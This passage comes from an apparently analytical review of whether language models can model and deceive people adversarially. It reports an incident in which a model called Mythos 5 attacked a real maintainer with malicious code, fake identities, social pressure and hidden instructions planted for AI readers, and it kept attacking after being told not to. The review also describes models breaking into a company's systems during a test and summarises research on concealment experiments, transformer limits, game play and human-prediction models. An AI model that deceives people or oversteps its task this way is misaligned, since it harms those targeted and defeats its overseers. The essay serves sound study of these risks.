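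The tactics were also familiar. People have often used fake accounts to create the appearance of support, and a model's training text presumably describes many such schemes. Mythos 5 could have followed the general pattern without estimating how this maintainer would respond. To rule that out, we would need to know whether it would have written different messages to a maintainer with different beliefs.

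### Whom the model thought it was deceiving

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests it may have taken them for characters in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. They also asked the model directly about the situation.

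After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task.

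Even if Mythos 5 mistakenly believed that the maintainer was simulated, it could still have been modelling someone. It had to persuade whoever was reading its messages, and that reader was in fact a person. The incident is also slight evidence that it distinguished between kinds of reader, since it directed social pressure at humans and separately planted hidden instructions where it expected AI systems to read them.

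The replays are good evidence about the model's propensity to attack, but they provide little evidence either way about how well it can predict people. The researchers changed whether the maintainer was real, and the model's actions stayed the same. That fact matters much more to the ethics of the attack than to its chances of success, so a system aiming only to get the code approved would have had little reason to change its behaviour. A test of modelling would change facts that affect whether the deception works, such as whether the maintainer already suspects that two accounts belong to the same person.

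Other models show the same propensity as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a newer OpenAI model made such attacks more often than its predecessors and also used fake identities. None of these simulations involved a real human target, so they cannot show whether the deception would have worked.

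### A machine that deceives by tossing coins

Shkolnikov objects to inferring a deceptive mechanism from deceptive behaviour. Suppose a machine tosses two coins. The first determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine says that it will trade and won't admit it. If it then does as it said, it looks deceitful. But the result of the second toss didn't depend on the first, on the user's beliefs, or on anything the machine stood to gain.

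The rate of deceptive behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it. If each coin were weighted to give its guilty answer 90% of the time, the machine would trade and conceal it in 81% of cases, but it would still be tossing coins. To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to check whether the report depends on the things a deceiver would care about.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The paper describes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer deceit from behaviour.

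*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. Suppose the coin machine has made the trade but has not yet tossed the second coin. It has no plan for what to report at that point, but if asked afterwards what it had been planning, it would still give an answer. The same mistake is easy to make with language models because they compute each answer from all the text so far, including the latest question. The reason a model gives after a lie may have played no part in causing the lie.

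*Selection misattribution* is assuming that a model preferred the answer it gave. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random from the likelier ones. A model that assigns 80% probability to a true answer and 20% to a false one will therefore sometimes give the false one.

*Utility misattribution* is assuming that a model prefers a false answer because of what the deception would achieve, when the model may simply be wrong. Shkolnikov suggests comparing a false denial by a system that made the trade, which protects its gains, with a false confession by one that did not, which gains nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, this is evidence that the benefit matters. The comparison is not enough by itself, because a machine that always denied trading would show the same pattern. Changing what the recipient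 already knows is a better test, since that machine's answer would stay the same.

*Emergence misattribution* is assuming that a model devised a deceptive strategy or objective that actually came from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script, which may deceive the listener even though someone else devised the strategy.

All four objections apply to the 2023 trading study to some degree, emergence misattribution most clearly. The researchers supplied the role and the pressure, and they sampled GPT-4's answers with considerable randomness. Once GPT-4 had made the trade, the trade became part of the text it used to compute its next step. A chance early choice could therefore have led to consistent concealment without any plan at the start.

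The incident is harder to explain by random selection, which might account for one lie but is a poor explanation for several fake identities serving the same end. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 reasoned about how to disguise malicious code before acting. Such reasoning becomes part of the text that later steps draw on, so it can influence them, unlike an explanation given afterwards. An accidental early step could still have started the whole scheme. The replays do not rule this out, because they began when the attack was already under way.

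### What two open models did

Shkolnikov tested Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B for each mistake. Both models are open, so Shkolnikov could read the probabilities they assigned to each answer before the software selected one.

To test for deferred commitment, the researcher told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time. When asked later what they had chosen, the models spread their answers across the ten options, which means they had not made a choice. When the prompt stated a secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could stick to a choice reliably, but only when it was in the text.

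The test for selection misattribution used an equipment log and simple counting questions. The sampling rules left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one response in five was false. Chance selection therefore does produce false statements, but even in this test it could do so in only a minority of cases.

The tests that bear most on adversarial modelling used a version of the trading scenario. The model had already received the tip and traded on it, and a manager called Amy was about to ask about it. The researcher measured how strongly the model preferred to conceal the tip:

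q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

Here P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) that of the truthful one. If the model gives 30% to the deceptive answer and 60% to the truthful one, q is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. The value of q itself matters less than how it changes when one sentence of the prompt is changed.

| What changed in the prompt | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not already know about the tip, average over questions | +33 points | +13 points |
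| The same change, with positively framed questions | +59 points | +25 points |
| The same change, with negatively framed questions | +8 points | +1 point |
| The prompt states the deceptive tactic as well as the goal and circumstances | +48 points | +24 points |
| The same addition, when the model reasons first | +36 points | +29 points |

In one condition, the prompt said that Amy knew only what the report told her, and in the other, that she had already seen the message containing the tip. Although concealing the tip made no difference to the money, both models were more inclined to conceal it when Amy did not know about it, which would not happen if they were choosing at random.

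The strength of the effect depended heavily on how the question was framed. Answering "No" conceals the tip when the question is positive ("Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?"), while answering "Yes" conceals it when the question is negative ("Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?"). Someone who was hiding the tip because Amy didn't know about it should hide it about equally often under both framings, but Qwen's effect almost disappeared under the negative one.

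This may be partly because the sentence saying that Amy knows also makes a model more likely to say "Yes" to any question about the merger. That would enlarge the effect for positive questions, where "Yes" is an admission, and shrink it for negative ones. If the two influences add, Gemma's results split into about 33 points from Amy's knowledge and 26 from a general tendency to say "Yes", and Qwen's into 13 and 12. The averages would then be reasonable estimates of the effect of Amy's knowledge. But probabilities rarely add so neatly, and Shkolnikov warns against quoting the averages without the results for each framing.

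Another problem is that the sentence about what Amy knows also repeats the fact that the model received the tip early. The models may have answered more truthfully because the truth appeared twice in the prompt, without taking account of Amy. A follow-up experiment varied which records Amy held and added control sentences to separate the effect of her knowledge from that of the wording. The first run failed the experiment's own checks, and the revised version did not establish that a change in Amy's beliefs was responsible.

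In both models, a statement about what the listener knew affected whether the model preferred to tell the truth. That sensitivity is part of what a deceiver needs, but the experiment doesn't show that the models worked out what Amy would believe after each possible answer.

It is also unclear how far the models were pursuing a goal. When concealment protected the profits, telling the models that their objective was to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. When concealment would cost them the profits, a model following this objective should have become more honest, but concealment still rose by 3 and 4 points. Going by these figures, the instruction acted more like a cue to behave as a ruthless trader than like the U in the formula. But the models failed some of the checks on whether they had understood which answer would cost money, so Shkolnikov treats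 this comparison as exploratory. Stronger models might have understood the payoffs and acted on them.

### Who supplied the goal and who supplied the tactic

Emergence misattribution covers both the goal and the tactic, but the two have different consequences for adversarial modelling. The origin of the goal doesn't matter here, because the formula takes U as given. A fraudster who tells a model to get money out of someone has supplied the goal, and the model may pursue it very skilfully. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the system. The goal's origin matters much more for whether a model has aims of its own, which the paper calls a question of agency.

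It matters who came up with the tactic. If a prompt tells a model exactly which lie to tell, the person who wrote the prompt may have made all the predictions about the victim, like the designer who programs a rock-paper-scissors machine to favour paper. To show that the model can make such predictions itself, researchers need to give it a goal and see whether it finds an effective tactic.

Shkolnikov compared three prompts. The first gave only the trading role. The second added the goal of keeping the profits and a warning that disclosing the tip would forfeit them. The third also stated the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen over the second prompt.

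The gap remained when the models reasoned first, at 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. The researcher cut off each piece of reasoning before the sentence where the model settled on an answer, because otherwise the measurement would partly have tested whether the model agreed with itself. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one was not preregistered (its design and analysis were not publicly fixed in advance), but the design was written down before data collection began.

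Giving the models a goal and a motive did not have the same effect as explicitly instructing them to deceive. This is weak evidence that they could not have found the tactic themselves, because Amy's question had only two possible answers and left them very little to invent. They may have recognised that "No" would protect the profits but preferred to be honest, as their developers had trained them to be. In that case, the gap reflects their propensity to deceive and is little evidence of what they are capable of. Shkolnikov accepts that the experiment does not show that models cannot derive deceptive strategies.

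The incident is better evidence on this point. Mythos 5 had a goal and a vast range of possible actions, and it arrived at a scheme involving fake identities, pressure and a cover-up, though nobody gave it a deceptive tactic. The parts of the scheme may well have come from its training text. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about another incident in July 2026, in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test supplied their objective, and the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. Shkolnikov regards the break-in as strong evidence of capability and of a risk to human control, but not of malicious intent by the models.

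A system that uses familiar tactics could still be modelling people adversarially, because human con artists also learn most of their tricks from other people. Their skill lies in choosing the right trick for a particular victim and changing it when the victim becomes suspicious. Mythos 5 clearly chose tactics that suited its goal, and it responded when people challenged it. But nobody has shown that its choices depended on accurate predictions about those people, and since the attempt failed, its outcome gives no reason to assume that they did.

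So the third premise of the argument from deception holds in a weak sense. Some models choose misleading actions that serve a goal they have been given, and at least two respond to information about what the listener knows. The evidence does not show that any of them invented a deceptive strategy independently of its prompt and training. The argument for adversarial modelling doesn't require that, but it does require the choice of deception to depend on a prediction about the victim. The incident and the experiments each provide part of the evidence for this. The incident involved real people and an unrequested deceptive scheme, but nobody varied what those people knew under controlled conditions. The experiments did vary what the recipient knew, but she was fictional and the models only had to answer yes or no.

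The deception evidence counts heavily against sceptics who claim that present models cannot plan to mislead anyone. It counts much less against the narrower claim that models are bad at inferring what a particular stranger believes, because the models that deceived successfully in Hagendorff's tests were given the other party's beliefs in writing.

### Evidence from inside the network

It is hard to show from behaviour alone that a model's deception is not due to chance, habit or an unintended cue in the prompt. Looking inside the network could help. Shi and colleagues predict that the two kinds of deception will look different there. A model that misleads as a side effect of training may represent the correct answer internally while giving a false one. A model that deceives strategically should also represent what the recipient believes and what the model would gain by misleading them. They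 do not test this prediction.

A probe that could read the beliefs a model attributes to Amy from its internal activity would be a start, but it would not show that the model used them. The models that Sobotka and colleagues probed often failed to use their internal estimates. Researchers therefore have to intervene. They could change the network's representation of what Amy believes, without changing the prompt, and see whether the model becomes more or less inclined to conceal the tip. This would avoid the problem that telling the model about Amy's knowledge also reminds it of the truth.

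The intervention would need to target the model's representation of Amy's beliefs specifically. A deceiver has to keep what it treats as true separate from what the victim thinks is true, so an intervention that changed both could make the model give a false answer simply by making it mistaken. Shkolnikov cites *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) for evidence that changing a model's internal activity can affect how it handles truth, but that evidence concerns what the model itself treats as true.

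## Whether the architecture itself sets a limit

Sceptics who argue from architecture point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, its weights stay the same during use, and it keeps nothing once a conversation ends. Whether any of these properties stops it from modelling people adversarially depends on what it can do with the text in its context window.

### From a conversation to the next token

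A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings every position information from the positions before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define it using three vectors for each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Leaving out a final matrix multiplication, position i receives

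y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, where α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here j and m run over position i and all earlier positions, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights α_ij add up to 1, so y_i is a weighted average of the values. The positions whose keys best match the query get the largest weights. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

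Attention is enough for a simple opponent model. Suppose the text records 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which someone played rock ten times, and paper and scissors five times each. If the values mark which move the person made and the attention weights are all 1/20, the weighted average is 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. This is the predicted distribution P from the worked example, and later layers can use it to choose paper. With a different query, attention could average only the rounds that followed a loss, which would show how this person tends to play after losing. The prediction changes with every new round, although the network's parameters stay the same.

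### Too little computation

A tally ignores the order of events, which often matters with people. The same joke may charm someone who trusts the speaker and alarm someone who has begun to doubt them. A crude model of a fraud victim might be a finite-state machine, with three states (trusting, doubtful and alarmed) and a rule for how each message moves the victim between them. To know the victim's current state, the fraudster has to apply the rule to every message in order.

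Theorists have found limits for this kind of problem. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of its input. These circuits are made of simple logic gates, including some that test whether most of their inputs are true, and have the same number of layers however long the input is. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes many problems that ordinary computers solve easily, including simulating some finite-state machines. If so, no such transformer that answers immediately can solve those problems for inputs of every length, whatever its training.

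But nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes these problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas conversations are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with 32 layers can follow a finite-state machine through 107 updates in a single pass, and one with 80 layers through about 440,000. The network can work out the joint effect of the first and second updates while it works out that of the third and fourth, then combine the results, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. For problems of this type, a chain of inferences can therefore be much longer than the number of layers. If each message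 counts as one update, even the smaller network could keep track of the fraud victim through a hundred messages.

These results show what some setting of the weights could do, but training might not produce that setting. However, Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on hard problems of this kind, and the depth the models needed closely matched the theory.

Longer problems become solvable once the model writes down intermediate steps, because the text can then hold results that don't fit into one pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much this adds. For an input of length n and t(n) written steps, where t(n) is at least n, they proved that

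TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in t(n) written steps. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. So a transformer needs only about as many written steps as the Turing machine takes. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, transformers can simulate every finite-state machine. If it is polynomial in that length, they can solve exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

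The proof shows how text can replace memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer has no tape, but if it writes down every move, it can add up the moves to find the machine's current position, look back to the last time the machine was there, and read the symbol the machine wrote. This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. More recently, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) reported that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

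A sceptic who argues from limited computation therefore has to name some part of modelling people that would take an impractical number of written steps. None of the sceptics discussed so far has named one, and human fraudsters model people in real time. Two practical problems remain. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that a polynomial number of passes through a large network is likely to be intractable in practice, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it.

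### Weights that do not change

Maloo makes the objection about fixed weights in two footnotes. In one, Maloo argues that a model can't adjust to an opponent who is probing it, because it doesn't observe the probing as it happens. This is wrong as a claim about the architecture, because the probe is in the text before the model replies and attention can reach it. A model may fail to recognise a probe, but better training could correct that. In the other footnote, Maloo observes that language models don't learn from being exploited the way people do over a career, which is true of any model with frozen weights.

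A frozen network can still adapt to an opponent if training has given it a procedure for learning. The weights store the procedure, and the vectors the network computes from the current text store what it has learned about this opponent. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a way to deliberately train a model to adapt to opponents during play. The researchers generated a varied set of opponents, used reinforcement learning to find good play against each, and recorded the games. They then trained a single transformer on these records with a planned curriculum. Using only the history of play in its context, the transformer quickly learned to exploit opponents whose strategies it had not been told. This comes close to the result that the architectural argument rules out, a trained and frozen model that adapts to strangers.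 The opponents were generated strategies, though, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model would do against a person trying to mislead it.

*Transformers as Game Players* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee that transformers can learn to play two-player zero-sum games in context, even when neither player sees the other's actions, if the transformer can represent the required learning algorithm. But the transformers learn equilibrium play, which doesn't require a model of the opponent, so the result bears on whether frozen networks can learn a new game rather than whether they can learn to model a new person.

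Through in-context learning, a frozen network can apply the procedure it learned in training, but it can't improve that procedure after losing to an opponent. Byrnes's argument concerns this gap. Most frauds and negotiations, however, follow patterns that people have written about at length.

### Records that last

Developers use external memory to make up for the loss of past conversations. The software saves notes on a person in a file or database and adds the relevant ones to the context when the person returns. In the formula, h then starts with last month's observations instead of being almost empty. The network processes the notes like any other text, so its design doesn't have to change.

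Transformers don't need external memory for computing power. Some earlier proofs that they can simulate Turing machines assumed it, but Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof does not. In practice, external memory lets a system keep information for longer and store more than its context can hold. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a maximum context length, which is ample for one negotiation but may not be enough for years of correspondence.

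Here, "architecture" means the design of the network, so adding a notebook to a transformer doesn't change its architecture, because the notebook is part of the software around the model. Although a transformer alone can't remember its victim from one month to the next, a system built on one can, and that matters more to the victim.

Notes can still fail. The model may record the wrong detail, or the software may retrieve a note that no longer applies. Engineers can reduce these errors without a new kind of network.

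### What game-playing systems show

Pluribus beat professional poker players with a strategy developed by playing against copies of itself and refined by searching ahead during play. The strategy was close to equilibrium play and did not depend on the habits of the individuals at the table. Maloo attributes Pluribus's success to "deep adversarial modeling", but Pluribus did no such modeling in the sense used here, so its success is poor evidence about whether machines can model people.

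The same point applies to bluffing. DeepNash, a neural network from DeepMind, learned entirely by self-play to bluff in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. For example, it advances a weak piece as though it were a strong one. But bluffing at the right frequency is part of good play against any competent opponent, so a bluff in a game, like a lie in a transcript, does not by itself show that the system predicted anything about the other person.

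Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, comes much closer to the definition. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so a strategy that works against copies of itself may fail with people, who have their own conventions. Cicero predicted the other players' moves with a model trained on human games. It planned its own moves against those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero's performance as human-level.

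Cicero thus had a predictor of human behaviour, a search procedure and a competitive aim, and it played against real people. It shows that a system built with these methods can model people adversarially, at least to some extent. It doesn't show what a language model can do alone, because a separate program did the planning. Its predictions also relied mostly on how people generally play, the state of the game and the messages, rather than on long study of one individual.

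*Game Arena* tests language models without a separate planner. In early 2026, ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player poker against one another. The designers made it easy to study an opponent by giving each model the full history of up to 100 hands and revealing both players' cards after every hand. The prompt told the models to play close to equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every deal twice, with the cards swapped.

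GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands, and was the only model to come out ahead of all nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 per 100 hands. Grok 4 beat only three of its nine opponents in a majority of matches, but it came third overall because its wins were large. It may have been good at exploiting weak players, but weak players also lose heavily to a sound strategy that doesn't adapt to them.

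These win rates don't separate opponent modelling from general poker skill. A study could separate them by checking whether a model wins more in the last 20 hands of a session than in the first 20, and whether the improvement disappears when the model can't see the history. *Poker Arena* (2026) tests opponent modelling more directly. It uses the models' written reasoning to score how well they read their opponents, then tests whether those reads change how the models play.

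Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had models play about 31,000 games of Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and have to avoid being voted out in open discussion. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best, both as werewolves and as the villagers trying to expose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, a villager with secret information, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

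Gemini 3 Pro and Flash were the strongest models at Werewolf, but Pro lost money at poker. The same network may do very well at one game of hidden information and fail at another, so a single failure is weak evidence that the architecture sets a limit. Every opponent was a language model, so these results don't measure how well the models read people.

### How well a transformer can predict people

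*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the predictor. It describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all written out as text. The fine-tuning added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on one graphics processor.

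The researchers then tested Centaur on people who weren't in its training data. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models (negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, where lower is better). It also did better than Llama on experiments that were absent from its training, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the training data didn't cover. In another test, based on four economic games, it correctly predicted people's responses 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time.

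In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks in one condition and replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J" in another. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, so it seemed to rely on statistical patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. But they did worse than chance when the researchers replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points". The models were therefore using the content of the experiment, at least in most tasks. The researchers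 also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments, but larger models had a clear advantage in unfamiliar ones. A small model may therefore be enough to predict familiar behaviour, while the unfamiliar situations that sceptics care about require a much larger one.

Another criticism matters more for adversarial use. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice from generating a realistic series of choices. In one of their tasks, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice well when given all the previous ones, but when it generated the whole series itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all.

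A system that plans several moves ahead needs such a series, because it has to predict the person's second response before it has seen the first. Namazova and colleagues also point out that a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice can score well even though it misses every switch. Those errors hurt an adversary most. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Arai and colleagues, players recovered against the program when they changed their rule.

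*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but proposes no mechanism for how people think. That is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but adversarial modelling requires only predictions that are good enough to use.

Predicting a particular individual is harder than predicting people in general. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues gave models participants' age, nationality, education and similar details. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted each person's choices. A person's past behaviour seems to help more. In *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues had 591 people complete several kinds of task and trained a model to predict their choices in one task from their behaviour in another. It outperformed Centaur on people who weren't in its training data, and the gain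 depended on giving it that person's own record.

However, the gain was small. When predicting choices about risk and delay from a different kind of task, Cross-Centaur scored 0.720 (a typical probability of about 49%), compared with 0.802 (about 45%) for Centaur and 0.735 (about 48%) for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model without any such training.

The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues also found that the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, make it worse at predicting people. Among the Qwen models, the gap between the raw model and the assistant has widened with each generation. Both have the same architecture, so the loss comes from training. Tests of commercial chatbots may therefore underestimate how well transformers can predict human behaviour. Centaur is further evidence of this, since fine-tuning on human choices improved its predictions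 even in experiments that were not in its training data.

### Impossible or only expensive

Part of each architectural objection concerns something the architecture strictly cannot do, or cannot do if a widely believed conjecture is true. The rest of each objection concerns the resources a task requires and how reliably the system can do it.

| Objection | What is impossible | What is only costly or unreliable |
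|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | Solving some step-by-step problems of unlimited length in a single pass, if the conjecture about TC⁰ holds | Writing out the steps without mistakes |
| Fixed weights | Improving the learning procedure itself during use | Adapting to an opponent through the context |
| No lasting record | Remembering a past conversation without any outside help | Keeping useful notes and retrieving the right ones |

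None of these impossibility results rules out adversarial modelling. Conversations have a limited length, models can write out their reasoning, and developers can add memory. Predictions about a person also don't have to be exact to be useful, as the quarter-point gain from exploiting an opponent's habit in rock-paper-scissors shows.

The strongest remaining objection is about fixed weights. If exploiting a determined opponent requires ideas that the model's training didn't prepare it for, a frozen model may keep losing where a person would eventually learn. To conclude from this that transformers can't model people adversarially, a sceptic would have to show that exploiting ordinary victims also requires such ideas.

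## Whether models find out what a person believes and use it

Nothing in the transformer's design prevents a model from learning about a person during a conversation and acting on what it learns, but experiments are needed to show whether models do this. The most carefully controlled experiments test planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change it.

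### What question-and-answer tests leave out

Researchers usually test theory of mind in language models with written questions about stories like the one about Sally and her marble. Early studies found that models answered these questions well, and some researchers concluded that theory of mind can emerge from learning statistical patterns in text. Others changed small details of the stories and saw accuracy drop sharply, which suggests that the models relied on patterns common to this kind of test. Moore and colleagues note that papers from 2026 still report the same inconsistency.

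A model that handled every variation of these tests would still have shown only part of what an adversary needs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, object that the tests make the model a spectator and score it only on prediction. People mostly use theory of mind on someone they are dealing with, often to change that person's mind. A fraudster on the phone, for example, isn't told what the victim knows and wants, and has to notice what information is missing, find it out, and then decide what to say.

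Developmental psychologists test this in children by having them persuade someone, because the best argument depends on what the listener knows and cares about. The children usually choose between a few ready-made arguments, which is too easy for adults. Moore and colleagues built MindGames, a harder version for adults and language models.

### How MindGames works

A persuader has to get another player, the target, to choose a specific proposal out of three. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target knows only five. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters and may leave facts out but can't state false ones.

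In the 2025 study and the first experiment of a 2026 follow-up, the target was a program. It gave each proposal a total value

V(p) = Σ_a w_a · x(p, a)

and chose the proposal with the highest total. Here w_a is +1 if the target likes attribute a, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent, and x(p, a) is +1 if proposal p raises the attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it has no effect. The sum covers only the effects the target knows about. A language model, GPT-4o, classified what each message disclosed or asked, and the program sent a scripted reply. The target answered truthfully if the persuader asked what it knew or liked, but it volunteered nothing. It also never wondered why the persuader was leaving things out.

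For example, suppose the proposals are AI policies and the target likes all three attributes. The four facts below that the target doesn't see match an example in the follow-up paper. The other five are one way to complete the game under its rules.

| Effect on | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | None | Lowers it (target doesn't know) |
| Development speed | Raises it (target doesn't know) | Raises it (target doesn't know) | None |
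| Public trust | None | Raises it (target doesn't know) | Raises it |

The persuader wants A. At the start the target prefers C, because the only benefit it knows of is C's effect on public trust. Its totals then depend on what the persuader tells it:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
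| A raises development speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row A and C are tied, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier preference. Praising A is therefore not enough, and disclosing everything would lead the target to choose B. The persuader has to disclose one fact in favour of A and one against C, and say nothing about B. If this works, the persuader has in a small way used a prediction against the target's interests, because the target ends up with a proposal worth 1 to it when it could have had one worth 2.

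The right disclosures depend on the target's values. If this target disliked development speed, hearing that A raises it would lower A's total to −1. In the REVEALED condition, the screen shows the persuader what the target knows and likes, so the persuader can win with a single well-chosen message. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to ask. The persuader must realise that the target may know and value different things than they do, work out which questions to ask, recognise when the answers are enough, and predict the effect of each possible disclosure.

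Choosing a proposal at random would give the persuader a one-in-three chance, but the game is harder than that because the target starts out against the persuader's choice and would also reject it if fully informed. Moore and colleagues calculated the chance of winning by disclosing facts at random. Two of the nine facts are needed, two others spoil the result, and five make no difference. For n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is

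P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both spoilers. The bracket is the probability of disclosing both needed facts when every disclosure comes from the remaining seven. A random persuader is likely to miss a needed fact if it makes too few disclosures and to reveal a spoiler if it makes too many, so its best chance of success is 7.5%, with six disclosures. The researchers rounded this up to 10% and tested each result against that figure.

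### How people and models did

The 2025 study recruited 124 people in the United States, who played 202 HIDDEN and 199 REVEALED games and earned a dollar for each success. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview played about 200 games in each condition under the same instructions. The 2026 follow-up ran the same test on o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, with about 200 games per condition, and compared it with the people from the earlier study.

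| Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10–20% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The range for o1-preview's HIDDEN score comes from inconsistent figures in the 2025 paper. The paper reports that the model scored 68 points higher in REVEALED than in HIDDEN, which implies a HIDDEN score of 10%, and that people beat it by 11 points in HIDDEN, which implies 18%. Its comparison of game variants puts the score at 20%. The paper is still clear that people did significantly better than o1-preview in HIDDEN, and that o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% baseline.

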